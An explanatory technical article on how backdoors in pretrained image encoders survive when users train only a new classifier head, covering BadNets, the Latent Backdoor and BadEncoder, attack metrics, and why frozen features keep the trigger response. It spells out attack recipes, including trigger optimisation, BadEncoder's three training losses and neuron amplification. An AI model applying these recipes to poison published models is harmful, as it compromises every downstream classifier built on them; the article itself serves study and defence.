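# Backdoors in pretrained encoders when only a new classifier head is trained

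## Pretrained encoders, new heads and inherited backdoors

A pretrained encoder is a neural network that turns an input, such as a photograph, a sentence or a recording of speech, into a list of numbers that describes it. Companies and research groups train encoders on large datasets and publish them for others to build classifiers on. A backdoor is a hidden response that an attacker trains into a network. The network behaves normally unless an input contains a particular pattern, called the trigger, which makes it produce the result the attacker wanted. A classifier built on a backdoored encoder can inherit the backdoor even if the user trains it only on clean data. Many users keep the encoder's weights fixed, so the encoder still responds to the trigger as before, and their training determines only which label the classifier assigns to that response.

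### An encoder and its head

A small company that wants software to recognise traffic signs, but has a modest set of labelled photographs and doesn't want to train a vision model from scratch, might download a pretrained image encoder. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021), a study of attacks on such encoders, used this same task. The photographs came from GTSRB, a German benchmark with 43 kinds of sign, 39,200 training images and 12,600 test images.

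Developers often pretrain image encoders by self-supervised learning, which needs no human labels such as "stop sign". In the contrastive version, which Jia and colleagues used, the training procedure makes two randomly altered copies of each picture. It then adjusts the network to give the copies similar lists of numbers, called feature vectors, and to give different pictures dissimilar ones. Feng, Tao and colleagues (2023) observed in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* that the feature vectors of inputs from the same class cluster together even without labels in pretraining.

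Because of this clustering, a very simple classifier can do the rest. The company adds a head, the part that turns a feature vector into a label. Write φ(x) for the feature vector of an input x. A linear head holds a row of weights w_c and an offset b_c for each class c, and computes a score:

score_c(x) = w_c · φ(x) + b_c

The class with the highest score becomes the label. If the feature vector has 512 entries, a head for 43 signs has 43 × 512 = 22,016 weights and 43 offsets, compared with millions of weights in a typical encoder.

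Heads can be bigger than this. Jia and colleagues used one with two hidden layers, of 512 and 256 neurons. *Resolution scaling governs DINOv3 transfer performance in chest radiograph classification* (2025) describes a head of about 2.1 million parameters on a frozen encoder with 7 billion. When the head is a single linear layer, researchers call head-only training "linear probing". Here the term means training a task classifier on the encoder's features, not reading a model's internal states to interpret them.

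### What each kind of training changes

Let θ stand for all the weights of the encoder, so that the feature vector is φ_θ(x). In head-only training, the user runs gradient descent on the head and leaves θ at its pretrained values. In full fine-tuning, the user trains both θ and the head. In *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022) compare linear probing, a form of head-only training, with full fine-tuning, starting both from the same pretrained encoder.

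Partial unfreezing lies between head-only training and full fine-tuning. *Regula Sub-rosa* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes a network of N layers in which the user freezes the first K and trains the other N − K, including a new last layer. Setting K = N − 1 gives head-only training, and Yao and colleagues noted that Google's and Facebook's tutorials suggested this at the time. Users who unfreeze more layers usually pick the later ones. The usual reason, given in *Adaptation of Foundation Models for Medical Image Analysis* (Phuntsho, Abdullah and colleagues, 2025), is that early layers tend to hold general visual features and later layers more specialised ones. Some schedules unfreeze the layers one after another during training, so a model that starts frozen can finish with nearly every weight trained.

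Parameter-efficient fine-tuning is the easiest to misread. In LoRA, its best-known form, the user leaves each original weight matrix in place and trains a pair of small matrices whose product the model adds to it. *DinoDental* (2026), a comparison of ways to adapt an encoder to dental images, places these small matrices inside the encoder's attention and MLP layers and keeps the original weights fixed. The downloaded weights stay the same, yet the features change, because the new matrices help compute them. Adapters work similarly, passing a layer's output h through a narrow trainable bottleneck and adding the result back to h. Learned prompts are extra trainable vectors fed in with the input. These methods can train very few parameters. Phuntsho and colleagues report that some prompt methods train less than 0.02% of the model's parameters, and Jin, Gourabathina and colleagues (2026), in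 *Poison-then-Hide*, updated 2.54% in a LoRA run.

| Training regime | What the user trains | Can the features φ(x) change? |
|---|---|---|
| Head-only training | The head | No |
| Partial unfreezing | The head and some encoder layers, usually the last | Yes |
| Full fine-tuning | The head and all encoder weights | Yes |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning | A small set of added parameters, usually with a new head | Usually, although the original weights stay fixed |

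"The encoder was frozen" can describe setups with or without trainable parts inside the encoder or in front of it. The features are guaranteed to stay unchanged only if there are no such parts.

### Why users freeze encoders

The most obvious reasons to train only a new head are limited data and compute. Training millions of weights on a few labelled examples risks overfitting, and a small head trains faster. Phuntsho and colleagues compared linear probing with full fine-tuning for classifying lung nodules as malignant or benign, using 6,163 scans. Linear probing trained 131,329 parameters in about 26 minutes, while full fine-tuning trained 46,286,401 in about 73 minutes on the same type of GPU.

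Linear probing required less training but reached an AUC of only 0.595 on the validation data, against 0.900 for full fine-tuning. (AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random malignant case above a random benign one, so random guessing would score 0.5.) This result comes from one dataset, and a user who saw such a gap would presumably unfreeze the encoder.

Fine-tuning can also do worse than training only a new head when the test images differ in kind from the training images. Kumar and colleagues compared the two methods on ten benchmarks that include such images. On images like the training ones, fine-tuning averaged 85% accuracy, compared with 83% for training only the head. On the unfamiliar images, it averaged 59%, compared with 66%. They argue that fine-tuning shifts the features of familiar inputs more than those of unfamiliar ones, and the head then fits only the shifted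 features. A sign recogniser used in weather and on roads absent from its training photographs may therefore do better with a frozen encoder, provided the pretrained features are good.

Recent encoders give developers a further reason to freeze them. Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, present a family of image encoders from Meta that developers can use frozen for many tasks at once. The encoder, which requires the most computation, runs once per image, and each task needs only its own small module. With the encoder frozen, their system outperformed specialised fine-tuned ones at object detection and image segmentation, so developers no longer freeze encoders only because they lack the resources to fine-tune. *PMT* (2026) provides similar evidence for video, with a segmentation model on frozen features that roughly matches fully fine-tuned methods. The traffic-sign company could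 run one encoder on every camera frame and attach separate heads for signs and for pedestrians. Fine-tuning the shared encoder for signs would also change the features that the pedestrian head uses. But if the shared encoder is compromised, every head the company trains will depend on it.

### Backdoors in classifiers and in encoders

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) gave the now-standard example of a backdoor in *BadNets*. They built a classifier of US road signs that classified ordinary signs correctly but classified a stop sign as a speed-limit sign if it had a small marker on it, such as a yellow Post-it note. The backdoor reduced accuracy on clean images by less than 1%. They planted it by adding the marker to some of the training images and changing those images' labels. The share of training examples that an attacker alters in this way is called the poisoning rate.

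The sticker is the trigger, and "speed limit" is the target label. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines a trigger broadly, as a change or insertion that sets off behaviour the attacker chose, so a word in a text or a sound in a recording can also be a trigger. Some attacks are untargeted, meaning the attacker will accept any wrong answer. "Trojan" is a common term for much the same thing as a backdoor.

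A *BadNets*-style backdoor ties its trigger to one of the attacked classifier's labels, which makes it fragile when someone else reuses the network. The sign company has its own 43 classes, so it discards the old output layer and trains a new one. Yao and colleagues point out that conventional attacks tie the trigger only to the output layer, which the user replaces. However, Gu and colleagues had already found that a trigger can still do damage after retraining.

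The attacker targets the encoder's features because an encoder has no labels to attack. The attacker picks a reference input, a clean example of the class that triggered inputs should end up in, and trains the encoder until it gives any input with the trigger nearly the same feature vector as the reference input. In an example from Feng and colleagues, the reference input is a picture of a truck. A clean picture of a ship still gets the features of a ship, but adding the trigger gives it features like those of the truck, so a head later trained on clean pictures labels it "truck". For traffic signs, Jia and colleagues used a single picture of a priority sign from the internet as the reference input and a white square of 10 by 10 pixels in the corner of a 32-by-32 image as the trigger.

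The triggered features are the feature vector that the encoder outputs when an input carries the trigger. The trigger pathway is the computation inside the encoder that produces them. Both exist before the user has trained anything, but neither includes the label "priority sign". The user's head assigns that label because the triggered features lie where the features of priority signs lie.

### What the attacker controls

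The attacker acts before the victim downloads the encoder. Jia and colleagues consider both a provider who plants a backdoor in its own encoder and a third party who plants one in someone else's clean encoder and republishes it, for instance on GitHub. *BackdoorIDS* (2026) notes that an attacker with no access to the model can poison web-scale data that an honest developer then uses for pretraining. In *Model-Reuse Attacks on Deep Learning Systems*, Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2018) warn that updates are another opening, because developers are tempted to swap in a new version of a pretrained model without inspecting it. They also found that, of 16,167 machine-learning repositories active on GitHub in 2016, 2,220 used at least one of five popular pretrained networks.

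After the encoder is released, the user chooses the training data, the labels, the head and the training method, and the attacker controls none of them. Jia and colleagues assume that the attacker can neither see the user's data nor interfere with the training of the classifier. Ji and colleagues also assume that the attacker does not know whether the user will tune the encoder or only the head. In the running example, the attacker cannot add a photograph to the company's training set or make the company include a class for priority signs.

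These limits are somewhat looser than they seem. Jin and colleagues assume an attacker who can guess the general task and gather a small set of similar images, such as public chest X-rays if the attacker expects the model to be used for detecting pneumonia. An attacker who publishes a model also writes its instructions, and Yao and colleagues note that the attacker can use them to recommend which layers to freeze. Many users will follow the recommendation because it looks like ordinary good advice.

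Someone must still put the trigger on an input once the system is running, for example by placing a sticker on a real sign or editing an uploaded file. The backdoor also has to get past the user's own checks. Gu and colleagues model a user who tests the network on held-out examples and rejects it if the accuracy is too low, so a backdoor that lowered ordinary accuracy too far would get the network rejected.

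### Measuring an inherited backdoor

A user could notice a backdoor if it lowered clean accuracy, the share of correct labels on inputs without the trigger. Jia and colleagues trained one head on a clean encoder and another on a backdoored version of the same encoder. On ordinary traffic signs, the classifier with the clean encoder scored 81.84% and the one with the backdoored encoder scored 82.27%, so an accuracy test would have given the user no warning.

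The attack success rate, or ASR, measures the harm. The tester adds the trigger to the test inputs and counts how many receive the target label:

ASR = (triggered test inputs that receive the target label) / (all triggered test inputs)

The attack success rate (ASR) for the traffic signs was 98.64%. Some inputs would receive the target label without any backdoor, because a few of the test images really are priority signs and any classifier makes mistakes. The baseline ASR is the same measurement for a head trained on a clean encoder. It was 2.79%, so the backdoor accounts for nearly all of the effect.

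Baselines are sometimes higher. Jia and colleagues repeated the experiment on SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, with "one" as the target. The ASR was 99.14%, but the clean encoder already gave 37.53%, which they attributed to "one" being the most common digit in the data. The backdoor therefore added about 62 percentage points. The attack was still very successful, but the ASR alone overstates its effect.

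Jin and colleagues report a stricter measure, the flip rate, which counts only inputs that the trigger actually moves to the target label. It leaves out every input whose true class is the target, and it requires the classifier to have given some other label before the trigger was there:

flip rate = (inputs outside the target class that the classifier labels as the target only once they carry the trigger) / (all inputs outside the target class)

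Whether an attack counts as working can depend on whether it is measured by ASR or by flip rate. Jin and colleagues ran the attack of Yao and colleagues on Camelyon17, a set of tissue images labelled "tumour" or "no tumour". The target was "no tumour", and the user in the experiment fine-tuned the whole network. The ASR was 57.02%, but the flip rate was only 1.89%. Nearly all of the apparent successes were images that the classifier would have labelled "no tumour" anyway.

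With 43 traffic sign classes, the two measures should usually be close, since few inputs belong to any one class. An ASR near one half may not show that the attack worked if there are only two classes. Untargeted attacks need another measure because they have no target label. Jin and colleagues point out that the "ASR" reported for NeuBA, an untargeted attack, was the share of triggered images the classifier got wrong.

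## Why a new head leaves the encoder's response to the trigger unchanged

The head in the traffic-sign experiment was trained without any triggered images, yet 98.64% of triggered signs still received the attacker's label. This is partly because training the head doesn't change the encoder, so the triggered features stay as the attacker set them. Which label those features receive depends on where they lie relative to the clean features.

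### The same function before and after training

Write x′ for an input that carries the trigger. The finished classifier computes h(φ_θ(x′)), where h is the head. Head-only training changes h and leaves the encoder's weights θ alone, so for every triggered input

φ_θ(x′) after training = φ_θ(x′) before training

Training a new head leaves the encoder's features for a triggered photograph unchanged, whatever the training data, loss function, number of passes through the data or number of layers in the head. This would hold even if the user knew the trigger and added correctly labelled triggered photographs to the training set. The head might then learn a better label for the triggered features, but the features would not change.

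Common software makes this easy to check. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (fchollet, 2020), a guide to the Keras library, freezes one layer of a small network, trains the rest, and then confirms that the frozen weights match a copy saved beforehand. It also describes a workflow that takes less computation, in which the user runs the dataset through the encoder once, saves the outputs, and trains a small model on them, so the encoder needn't be in memory while the head trains.

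The encoder's unchanged response to the trigger does not determine the label. Depending on its weights and offsets, the head could give the triggered features any label, including the correct one, so we still need to work out how a head trained on clean data will classify them.

### Batch normalisation can break the equality

A user can block every gradient from reaching the encoder and still change it by accident. Many convolutional encoders contain batch-normalisation layers, which shift and rescale each feature using a mean and a variance. In training mode, such a layer takes both from the current batch of images. It also updates a running average of each, for use once training is over:

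running mean ← (1 − λ) · running mean + λ · batch mean

The update happens as data passes forward through the layer, so freezing the weights against gradient descent doesn't necessarily prevent it. *Partial transfusion* (2021), a study of these layers in transfer learning, therefore treats whether a layer is trainable separately from whether it is in training mode. PyTorch, a deep-learning library, sets λ to 0.1 by default, so after 50 batches the pretrained mean has a weight of only 0.9^50, about half a percent. With batches of 64, that is less than a tenth of one pass through GTSRB's 39,200 training photographs.

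Whether this happens depends on the library. In Keras, as fchollet explains, marking a batch-normalisation layer as untrainable also stops updates to its running statistics. In PyTorch, freezing the weights and switching the model to evaluation mode are separate settings, and according to PyTorch's *Autograd mechanics*, the user is responsible for the switch.

Readjusting the stored statistics to the new data can change the features substantially. *K for the Price of 1* (2018) trained only the last layer of MobileNetV2, a compact image network, with and without this readjustment. Readjusting lowered accuracy from 51.4% to 43.6% on car photographs and from 43.3% to 38.3% on aircraft. It barely changed accuracy on flowers, and raised it from 45.0% to 57.2% on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes.

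Updating the batch-normalisation statistics can change the encoder's response to the trigger as well as to clean images. Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2024) propose using this as a repair in *Evolutionary Trigger Detection and Lightweight Model Repair Based Backdoor Defense*. They say that certain activations rise above zero after normalisation when the trigger is present and stay below zero when it is absent, so different statistics could keep them below zero in both cases. Their "BN-cleaning" changes only the running means and variances, by passing images with the trigger through the network. A user who has only clean images would change the same statistics by an amount unrelated to the trigger, which might or might not weaken the backdoor.

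The derivations below assume an encoder in evaluation mode, where the equality is exact. Vision transformers mostly avoid the problem because they usually normalise each input by its own statistics and store none.

### Triggered features close to a reference input

Some attackers train the encoder so that triggered features imitate those of a reference input. Let r be the reference input's features and t the triggered features, and suppose that the distance between them is at most ε. If the head gives the reference input the label a, its margin over another class c is the amount by which a's score exceeds c's:

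m_c = (w_a − w_c) · r + (b_a − b_c)

Now put t in place of r. The offsets stay the same, and the margin changes by (w_a − w_c) · (t − r). A dot product can't be larger in size than the product of the two vectors' lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so the margin falls by at most ε‖w_a − w_c‖. The triggered input is therefore certain to receive the label a if

m_c > ε ‖w_a − w_c‖ for every other class c

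Dividing both sides by ‖w_a − w_c‖ turns the left side into the distance from the reference features to the boundary between a and c. So the attack works on any head that puts every boundary further from the reference features than the triggered features are. The attacker only has to make ε small and doesn't need to know the head's weights. Training that only scales up all the head's weights and offsets makes it more confident but doesn't help the user, because both sides of the original inequality grow by the same factor.

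The condition is sufficient but not necessary. Triggered features can be farther from the reference features than the condition allows and still get the label a, provided they differ in a direction that doesn't change the head's prediction. The label a is whatever label the head assigns to the reference input. If the head classifies the attacker's priority sign as a yield sign, it will classify the triggered inputs as yield signs too.

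ε is a distance, but Jia and colleagues report similarity as the cosine of the angle between two feature vectors, which ignores their lengths. For vectors scaled to length 1, a cosine of 0.99 corresponds to an ε of about 0.14. Without that scaling, two vectors can point in the same direction but lie far apart, and the offsets could then change the label.

Yao and colleagues had already given an informal version of the argument. Their lemma assumes that the user freezes at least the layers up to the one where the attacker matched the features. They argue that the similarity then carries through to the label however the user trains the remaining layers, and that the attack's success probability equals the classifier's accuracy on clean inputs. This doesn't quite follow, because trainable layers can magnify a small difference, and high accuracy on a class doesn't guarantee a wide margin around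 its examples. For a head with several layers, the derivation above still works if one replaces ‖w_a − w_c‖ with the maximum rate at which the score difference can change with the features. That rate could be much higher than for a single linear layer.

### Triggered features outside the span of clean features

A trigger might instead push the features in a direction that clean inputs never use. What the head does with such features follows from how gradient descent works on a linear layer. With the usual cross-entropy loss, one training example x_i contributes this gradient to the weights of class c:

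(p_c(x_i) − y_c(x_i)) φ(x_i)

Here p_c is the probability that the classifier currently gives class c, and y_c is 1 if c is the correct label and 0 otherwise. The bracket is a single number, so each update adds some multiple of clean feature vectors to w_c. After any number of updates,

w_c = w_c⁰ + Σ_i α_{c,i} φ(x_i)

where w_c⁰ holds the initial weights and each α is a number that training has built up. The vectors one can make by adding multiples of the clean features form their span, and training moves the weights only within it. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) gives the version without initial weights, w = Xᵀα, for a linear model. *GradOrth* (2023), a method for detecting unfamiliar inputs, relies on the same property of gradients in any fully connected layer, including with cross-entropy loss.

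Split the triggered features into a part inside the span, t_in, and a part at right angles to it, t_out. Every clean feature vector has a dot product of zero with t_out, which leaves

score_c(x′) = w_c · t_in + w_c⁰ · t_out + b_c

Training changes how the head responds to t_in, but its response to t_out depends only on its initial weights, which are usually random. PyTorch's *Linear* layer draws each weight uniformly between −1/√d and 1/√d, where d is the number of features. For a 512-entry feature vector, that range is about −0.044 to 0.044. With two classes, the resulting difference in score is typically around 0.036 per unit length of t_out. If t_out has length 10, it shifts the comparison by about 0.36, which would rarely overturn a confident label. At length 100, the shift is about 3.6, which often would. An attacker who relies on this effect therefore has to make t_out large.

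*Provable one-poison backdoor attacks on linear models and ReLU neural networks* (2025) describes the same geometry for an attacker who can poison the classifier's training data. If clean data has no component along some direction, a linear classifier can learn malicious weights along it from the poison, and these weights don't affect its output on clean inputs. When only the head is trained and the data is clean, there is no poison to learn from, so the head's weights along that direction come from its random initialization.

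### An example with three features

Suppose clean images of class A have the features (2, 0, 0) and clean images of class B have (0, 2, 0). Training sets the first two weights to (1, −1) for A and (−1, 1) for B, and the offsets are zero. Every clean image then scores 2 for its own class and −2 for the other. The third feature is always zero on clean images, so the third weights keep their initial values, and no test on clean images can reveal them.

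| Triggered features | Third weight for A | Third weight for B | Score for A | Score for B | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.2, 1.9, 0) | any | any | −1.7 | 1.7 | B |
| (2, 0, 10) | 0.1 | 0.6 | 3 | 4 | B |
| (2, 0, 10) | 0.6 | 0.1 | 8 | −1 | A |

The features (0.2, 1.9, 0) are about 0.22 from those of a clean B, (0, 2, 0), where B's margin over A is 4. The two classes' weight vectors differ by a vector of length 2.83 in the first two coordinates, so the margin can fall by at most 0.63. It falls by 0.6, to 3.4, so the head still predicts B, as the attacker intends. The third weights don't affect this result because the third feature is 0.

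Adding the trigger to a clean A image raises its third feature by 10, giving (2, 0, 10). The first two coordinates put A ahead by 4, so the image is classified as B only if B's initial third weight exceeds A's by more than 0.4. This happens when the weights are 0.1 for A and 0.6 for B. If those weights are swapped, the image keeps its correct label, but a triggered B image, with features (0, 2, 10), scores 4 for A and 3 for B and is classified as A. Both heads assign every triggered image to a single class, and which class it is depends on the random initial weights. The trigger would have no effect on a head whose third weights start at zero.

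### How exact the span argument is in practice

If a user trains the head on 100 labelled photographs and the encoder outputs 512 features, the clean features span at most 100 dimensions, and gradient descent can't change the head's weights in the other 412 or more. With GTSRB's 39,200 photographs, the clean features could well span the whole space, and then t_out, the trigger's component outside that span, is exactly zero. Even then, the weights may stay close to their initial values in directions where the clean features have only small components, because the gradients there are small.

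The choice of optimiser also matters. Wilson, Roelofs and colleagues (2017) point out in *The Marginal Value of Adaptive Gradient Methods in Machine Learning* that for a least-squares linear classifier, stochastic gradient descent stays within the span of the data, with or without momentum. Adam and similar methods can leave that span because they rescale each coordinate separately. Suppose every clean feature vector is a multiple of (2, 1). Gradient descent can change the weights only along (2, 1), but Adam's first step changes both coordinates by the same amount. That step is along (1, 1), which has a component at right angles to (2, 1). This can arise in ordinary use, since the Keras guide trains its head with Adam. But Adam still doesn't update a coordinate that is zero on every clean input, and the three-feature example comes out the same.

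Weight decay shrinks all weights slightly at each step, so the contribution of the initial weights also shrinks, though slowly. At a learning rate of 0.01 and a decay of 0.0001, it falls by about 1% over ten thousand steps of gradient descent.

Full fine-tuning can also leave the encoder's response to a trigger unchanged, at least in a simplified model. Kumar and colleagues analyse an encoder that is a single linear map, and show that gradient descent doesn't change its output for any input direction at right angles to the training inputs. A bright pixel in a corner that is black in every training image is one such direction. Gu and colleagues put their trigger in such a corner when they attacked a handwritten-digit classifier. Real encoders aren't linear, though, so one has to measure whether fine-tuning changes their response to a trigger.

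### The BadNets transfer experiment

In 2017, before the attacks designed for encoders appeared, Gu and colleagues tested whether an ordinary backdoor could survive a change of task. They trained a backdoored network on three classes of US traffic sign, then adapted it to recognise five classes of Swedish sign, as a user might. They kept the convolutional layers, which serve as the encoder here, widened the output layer to five classes and retrained all three fully connected layers from scratch on clean Swedish signs. The convolutional layers contained no batch normalisation. This was head-only training but not linear probing, because the head had three layers.

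| Network retrained on Swedish signs | Accuracy on clean signs | Accuracy on triggered signs |
|---|---|---|
| From an honest US network | 72.7% | 70.2% |
| From the backdoored US network | 74.9% | 61.6% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons amplified 20-fold | 68.3% | 45.1% |
| Backdoored, trigger neurons amplified 100-fold | 59.4% | 30.8% |

The trigger lowered the backdoored network's accuracy by 13.3 percentage points. It lowered the clean network's accuracy by 2.5 points, perhaps because a sticker hides part of the sign, so the backdoor accounts for roughly 11 points of the drop. The drop varied by type of sign. Accuracy on mandatory signs fell from 69.0% to 46.7% with the backdoored network, but only from 55.3% to 50.5% with the clean one. Accuracy on warning signs fell sharply with both networks, by 22.6 points with the backdoored one and 17.3 points with the clean one.

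This effect is much weaker than that of the same kind of attack on US signs, where accuracy on triggered images was 1.3%. The attacker had trained the trigger against the US labels, and it was not tied to any Swedish class. The trigger could make the new classifier wrong more often, but in this experiment the attacker had no control over which wrong answer it gave.

Gu and colleagues also found three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer of the US network that appeared to fire only when the trigger was present. After the retraining, the same neurons necessarily fired on triggered Swedish signs, because the convolutional layers were frozen. The more informative result is that the new layers reacted to these neurons even though their training data contained no triggered signs.

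The results with amplified trigger neurons fit the calculation about initial weights. Before releasing the network, the attacker multiplies the input weights of these neurons by a factor k, which makes their output on triggered signs far larger. If the retrained layers still had near-random weights on those neurons, a larger output should lower accuracy more. It did: at k = 20, accuracy on triggered signs fell to 45.1%, about 25 points below the honest network's.

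But accuracy on clean signs fell as well. If the neurons had not activated at all on clean Swedish signs, multiplying their input weights should have made no difference to accuracy on those signs beyond the randomness of retraining. Presumably clean signs activated them slightly, which would put the trigger's direction partly inside the span of the clean features, where training does affect the head. The attacker also gained less and less from further amplification. The gap between clean and triggered accuracy was 23.2 points at k = 20, 28.1 at k = 50 and 28.6 at k = 100.

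### Removing the response means editing the encoder

Newer networks don't necessarily devote separate neurons to a trigger. Karayalçin, Krček and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Directions in Vision Transformers*, looked for a direction in the activations instead. They took pairs of images, identical except for the trigger, and averaged the difference between the activations at a given layer. They then removed the resulting direction, written r̂ and scaled to length 1, from the network's weight matrices:

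W_new = W − r̂ r̂ᵀ W

After this change, the matrices' output has no component along r̂. Across 33 backdoored image classifiers, the average attack success rate (ASR) fell from 97.7% to 6.7%, while clean accuracy fell from 82.8% to 82.0%. The main failure was an attack on CIFAR-100 that blends a faint pattern into the whole image.

These matrices are the initial embedding and the output matrices of the attention and MLP layers. They all belong to the encoder, so head-only training doesn't change them. Karayalçin and colleagues edited complete classifiers rather than encoders with new heads. They don't offer the method as a defence, because computing r̂ requires the trigger, which a user who has just downloaded an encoder doesn't have.

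## Aiming the trigger at a class the user is expected to have

The *BadNets* trigger made a retrained classifier worse at recognising Swedish signs, but the attacker could not choose which wrong label it gave. An attacker can choose the label before the new head exists by making triggered features imitate those of a class the user is expected to have, such as priority signs. If a company trains a head to recognise priority signs and then puts it to use, the head will presumably label most clear pictures of them correctly. The company's training therefore attaches the priority-sign label to the features that the trigger imitates.

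### The Latent Backdoor

Yao and colleagues developed this idea in 2019 and called their attack the Latent Backdoor. Their slides for a talk on the attack, *Latent Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a doctoral student whose department plans to install face recognition. The student wants the system to mistake her for her supervisor so that she can approve her own thesis. She expects the department to build on a public face model. If that model recognises only celebrities, it has no label for her supervisor, which an ordinary backdoor would need.

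The attacker first gives the public model a temporary output layer and retrains it on photographs of the supervisor and of other people. The attacker then picks an intermediate layer, K_t, and designs a trigger for it. Yao and colleagues fixed the trigger in advance as a square in the bottom right corner covering 4% of the image. They then used an optimiser to choose the colours that bring layer K_t's output on triggered faces as close as possible to its output on photographs of the supervisor. The optimisation mattered a good deal, since the ASR stayed below 20% when they tried random patterns on traffic signs instead.

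The attacker then trains the network itself. For a clean image x with true label y, and the same image x′ with the trigger added, the loss is

J = ℓ(x, y) + λ · D(z(x′), μ)

Here ℓ is the usual classification loss, z(x′) is the output of layer K_t, and D is the mean squared error. The vector μ is the average output of layer K_t on clean photographs of the supervisor, and λ weights the second term. The first term keeps the network accurate on ordinary faces, while the second pulls the features of any face with the trigger towards μ.

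Because the second term contains no label, the attacker can replace the temporary output layer with the original one, which lists only celebrities, without disturbing the backdoor. The released model then has exactly the classes listed in its documentation. A defence that examines each output label for signs of a backdoor will find no label for the supervisor, because the department adds that label later, when it adds the supervisor to its system.

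Yao and colleagues' lemma assumes that the user freezes at least the first K_t layers and that the target class is one of the user's labels. An attacker wants a small K_t, so that the backdoor survives even if the user trains several of the last layers. In practice, Yao and colleagues could not set K_t much earlier than the last convolutional layer or the first fully connected one. Earlier layers can have very large outputs, about 25,000 numbers in the face model, and the attacker's training often failed to converge.

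### Four tasks, with many target images or one

Yao and colleagues tested the attack on four tasks. They adapted a model for the digits 0 to 4 to classify 5 to 9, and a model for German traffic signs to classify US signs. They adapted a celebrity face model twice, once to recognize 65 other people and once to identify 520 people by their irises.

| Task | Frozen layers | Target images | ASR | Average ASR with one target image | Clean accuracy, backdoored model | Clean accuracy, clean model |
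|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 3 of 4 | 45 | 96.6% | 46.6% | 97.3% | 96.0% |
| Traffic signs | 6 of 8 | 50 | 100% | 70.1% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Faces | 14 of 16 | 45 | 100% | 92.4% | 91.8% | 97.4% |
| Irises | 15 of 16 | 3 | 100% | 78.6% | 90.8% | 90.4% |

Only the digit and iris tasks retrain the last layer alone. In the other two, the user trains the last two layers, which counts as partial unfreezing if the encoder is everything before the output layer. The difference matters less here because the attacker matched the features at the last frozen layer, and the user trained only the layers after it. Those two layers could equally be treated as the head. Yao and colleagues also ran the face task with 15 of the 16 layers frozen, and the ASR was still 100%.

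The backdoor barely reduced clean accuracy except on faces, where accuracy fell by 5.6 percentage points. A user with a clean copy of the same model might notice a drop that large, but most users wouldn't have one.

The results with one target image are harder to interpret because Yao and colleagues report no baseline ASR. They added the trigger to images from the attacker's own collection, so in the digit task they tested a classifier for the digits 5 to 9 on images of 0 to 4. The classifier had to give each image one of its five labels, and perhaps a fifth would have been classified as the target without any backdoor, so the 46.6% ASR is fairly weak. The 78.6% ASR in the iris task is more impressive because, with 520 irises, almost none of it would be due to chance. Yao and colleagues suggest that the digit network did worst because its small size leaves the attacker less room to change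 its features.

The attacker also needs images from a few classes other than the target. In the face task, images of 8 other people were enough for an ASR of 100%, and images of 2 gave 83.6%.

In these four tests, the attacker's target images came from the same source as the user's training data, which a real attacker might not have access to. Yao and colleagues therefore ran three more tests with separate sources. For US stop signs, the attacker used phone photographs taken on the street. The ASR was 100%, or 67.1% on average when the attacker used only one photograph. For irises, the attacker cropped the target's eyes out of headshots found online, while the user trained on phone pictures of eight volunteers. The ASR was 90.8%, or 77.1% when the attacker used only one image.

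The last of these tests used politicians. The attacker had low-quality headshots, and the user had video frames. The ASR was 99.8%, or 90.0% with only one image. An attacker who didn't know which politician would matter later could target several at once, each with a separate trigger. The ASR stayed close to 100% for up to three targets and fell to 60% for nine.

### BadEncoder's three losses

The Latent Backdoor requires labelled images resembling the user's task. *BadEncoder* needs only a reference input, such as one picture of a priority sign, and a collection of unlabelled images that can show anything. Jia and colleagues call this collection the shadow dataset.

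The attack starts from a clean encoder φ and trains a copy of it, φ*. Write x_ref for the reference input, x′ for a shadow image x with the trigger, and s for the cosine similarity between two feature vectors. With one reference input, the three losses are

L₀ = − average over x of s(φ*(x′), φ*(x_ref))

L₁ = − s(φ*(x_ref), φ(x_ref))

L₂ = − average over x of s(φ*(x), φ(x))

and the attacker minimises L₀ + λ₁L₁ + λ₂L₂. Jia and colleagues set both weights to 1 in their main experiments.

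L₀ trains the encoder to give triggered images features similar to those of the reference input. On its own, L₀ can also be reduced by moving the reference input's features, so the two sets of features might meet somewhere that the user's head gives a different label. L₁ prevents this by keeping the reference features near where the clean encoder put them. L₂ does the same for ordinary images, which preserves clean accuracy.

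Jia and colleagues removed each loss in turn. They used STL10, a dataset of everyday objects in ten classes, with "truck" as the target. With all three losses, the ASR was 99.73%. Without L₀ it was 9.48%, about the same as for a clean encoder. Without L₁ it was 59.15%, apparently because the reference features drifted far enough to make many of the attacks fail.

Removing L₂ reduced clean accuracy from about 76% to 50%, as expected, but it also reduced the ASR to 9.09%. Jia and colleagues explain that the less accurate classifier no longer recognised the reference input as a truck. Keeping the encoder useful to its victim therefore helps the attack succeed as well as stay hidden.

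### BadEncoder's results

Jia and colleagues attacked four encoders. They had pretrained two small ones themselves, on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and STL10. The other two, both public, were an encoder that Google had trained on ImageNet, a collection of over a million photographs, and the image encoder of CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on 400 million pairs of images and text. The table gives the ASR, with the baseline for a head trained on the clean encoder in brackets.

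| Encoder | Traffic signs | House numbers | Everyday objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained on CIFAR-10 | 98.64% (2.79%) | 99.14% (37.53%) | 99.73% (10.38%) |
| Pretrained on STL10 | 95.04% (1.67%) | 97.64% (46.11%) | 98.51% (12.30%) |
| Google's ImageNet encoder | 98.93% (5.47%) | 99.93% (32.28%) | 99.99% (10.24%) |
| CLIP | 99.33% (5.37%) | 99.99% (20.79%) | 99.81% (10.00%) |

The baselines for house numbers are all high, so the backdoor itself adds about 52 to 79 percentage points there. It adds at least 86 points for signs and everyday objects.

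The attacker in these experiments did not need to know the details of the head. Shrinking the head's two hidden layers from 512 and 256 neurons to 128 and 64 left the ASR at 99.90%. Training the head for 100 passes through the data instead of 500 gave 99.96%. The lowest ASR, 93.96%, came from a learning rate ten times higher than the default. All of these tests used variations on one design, though, and none of the heads was linear.

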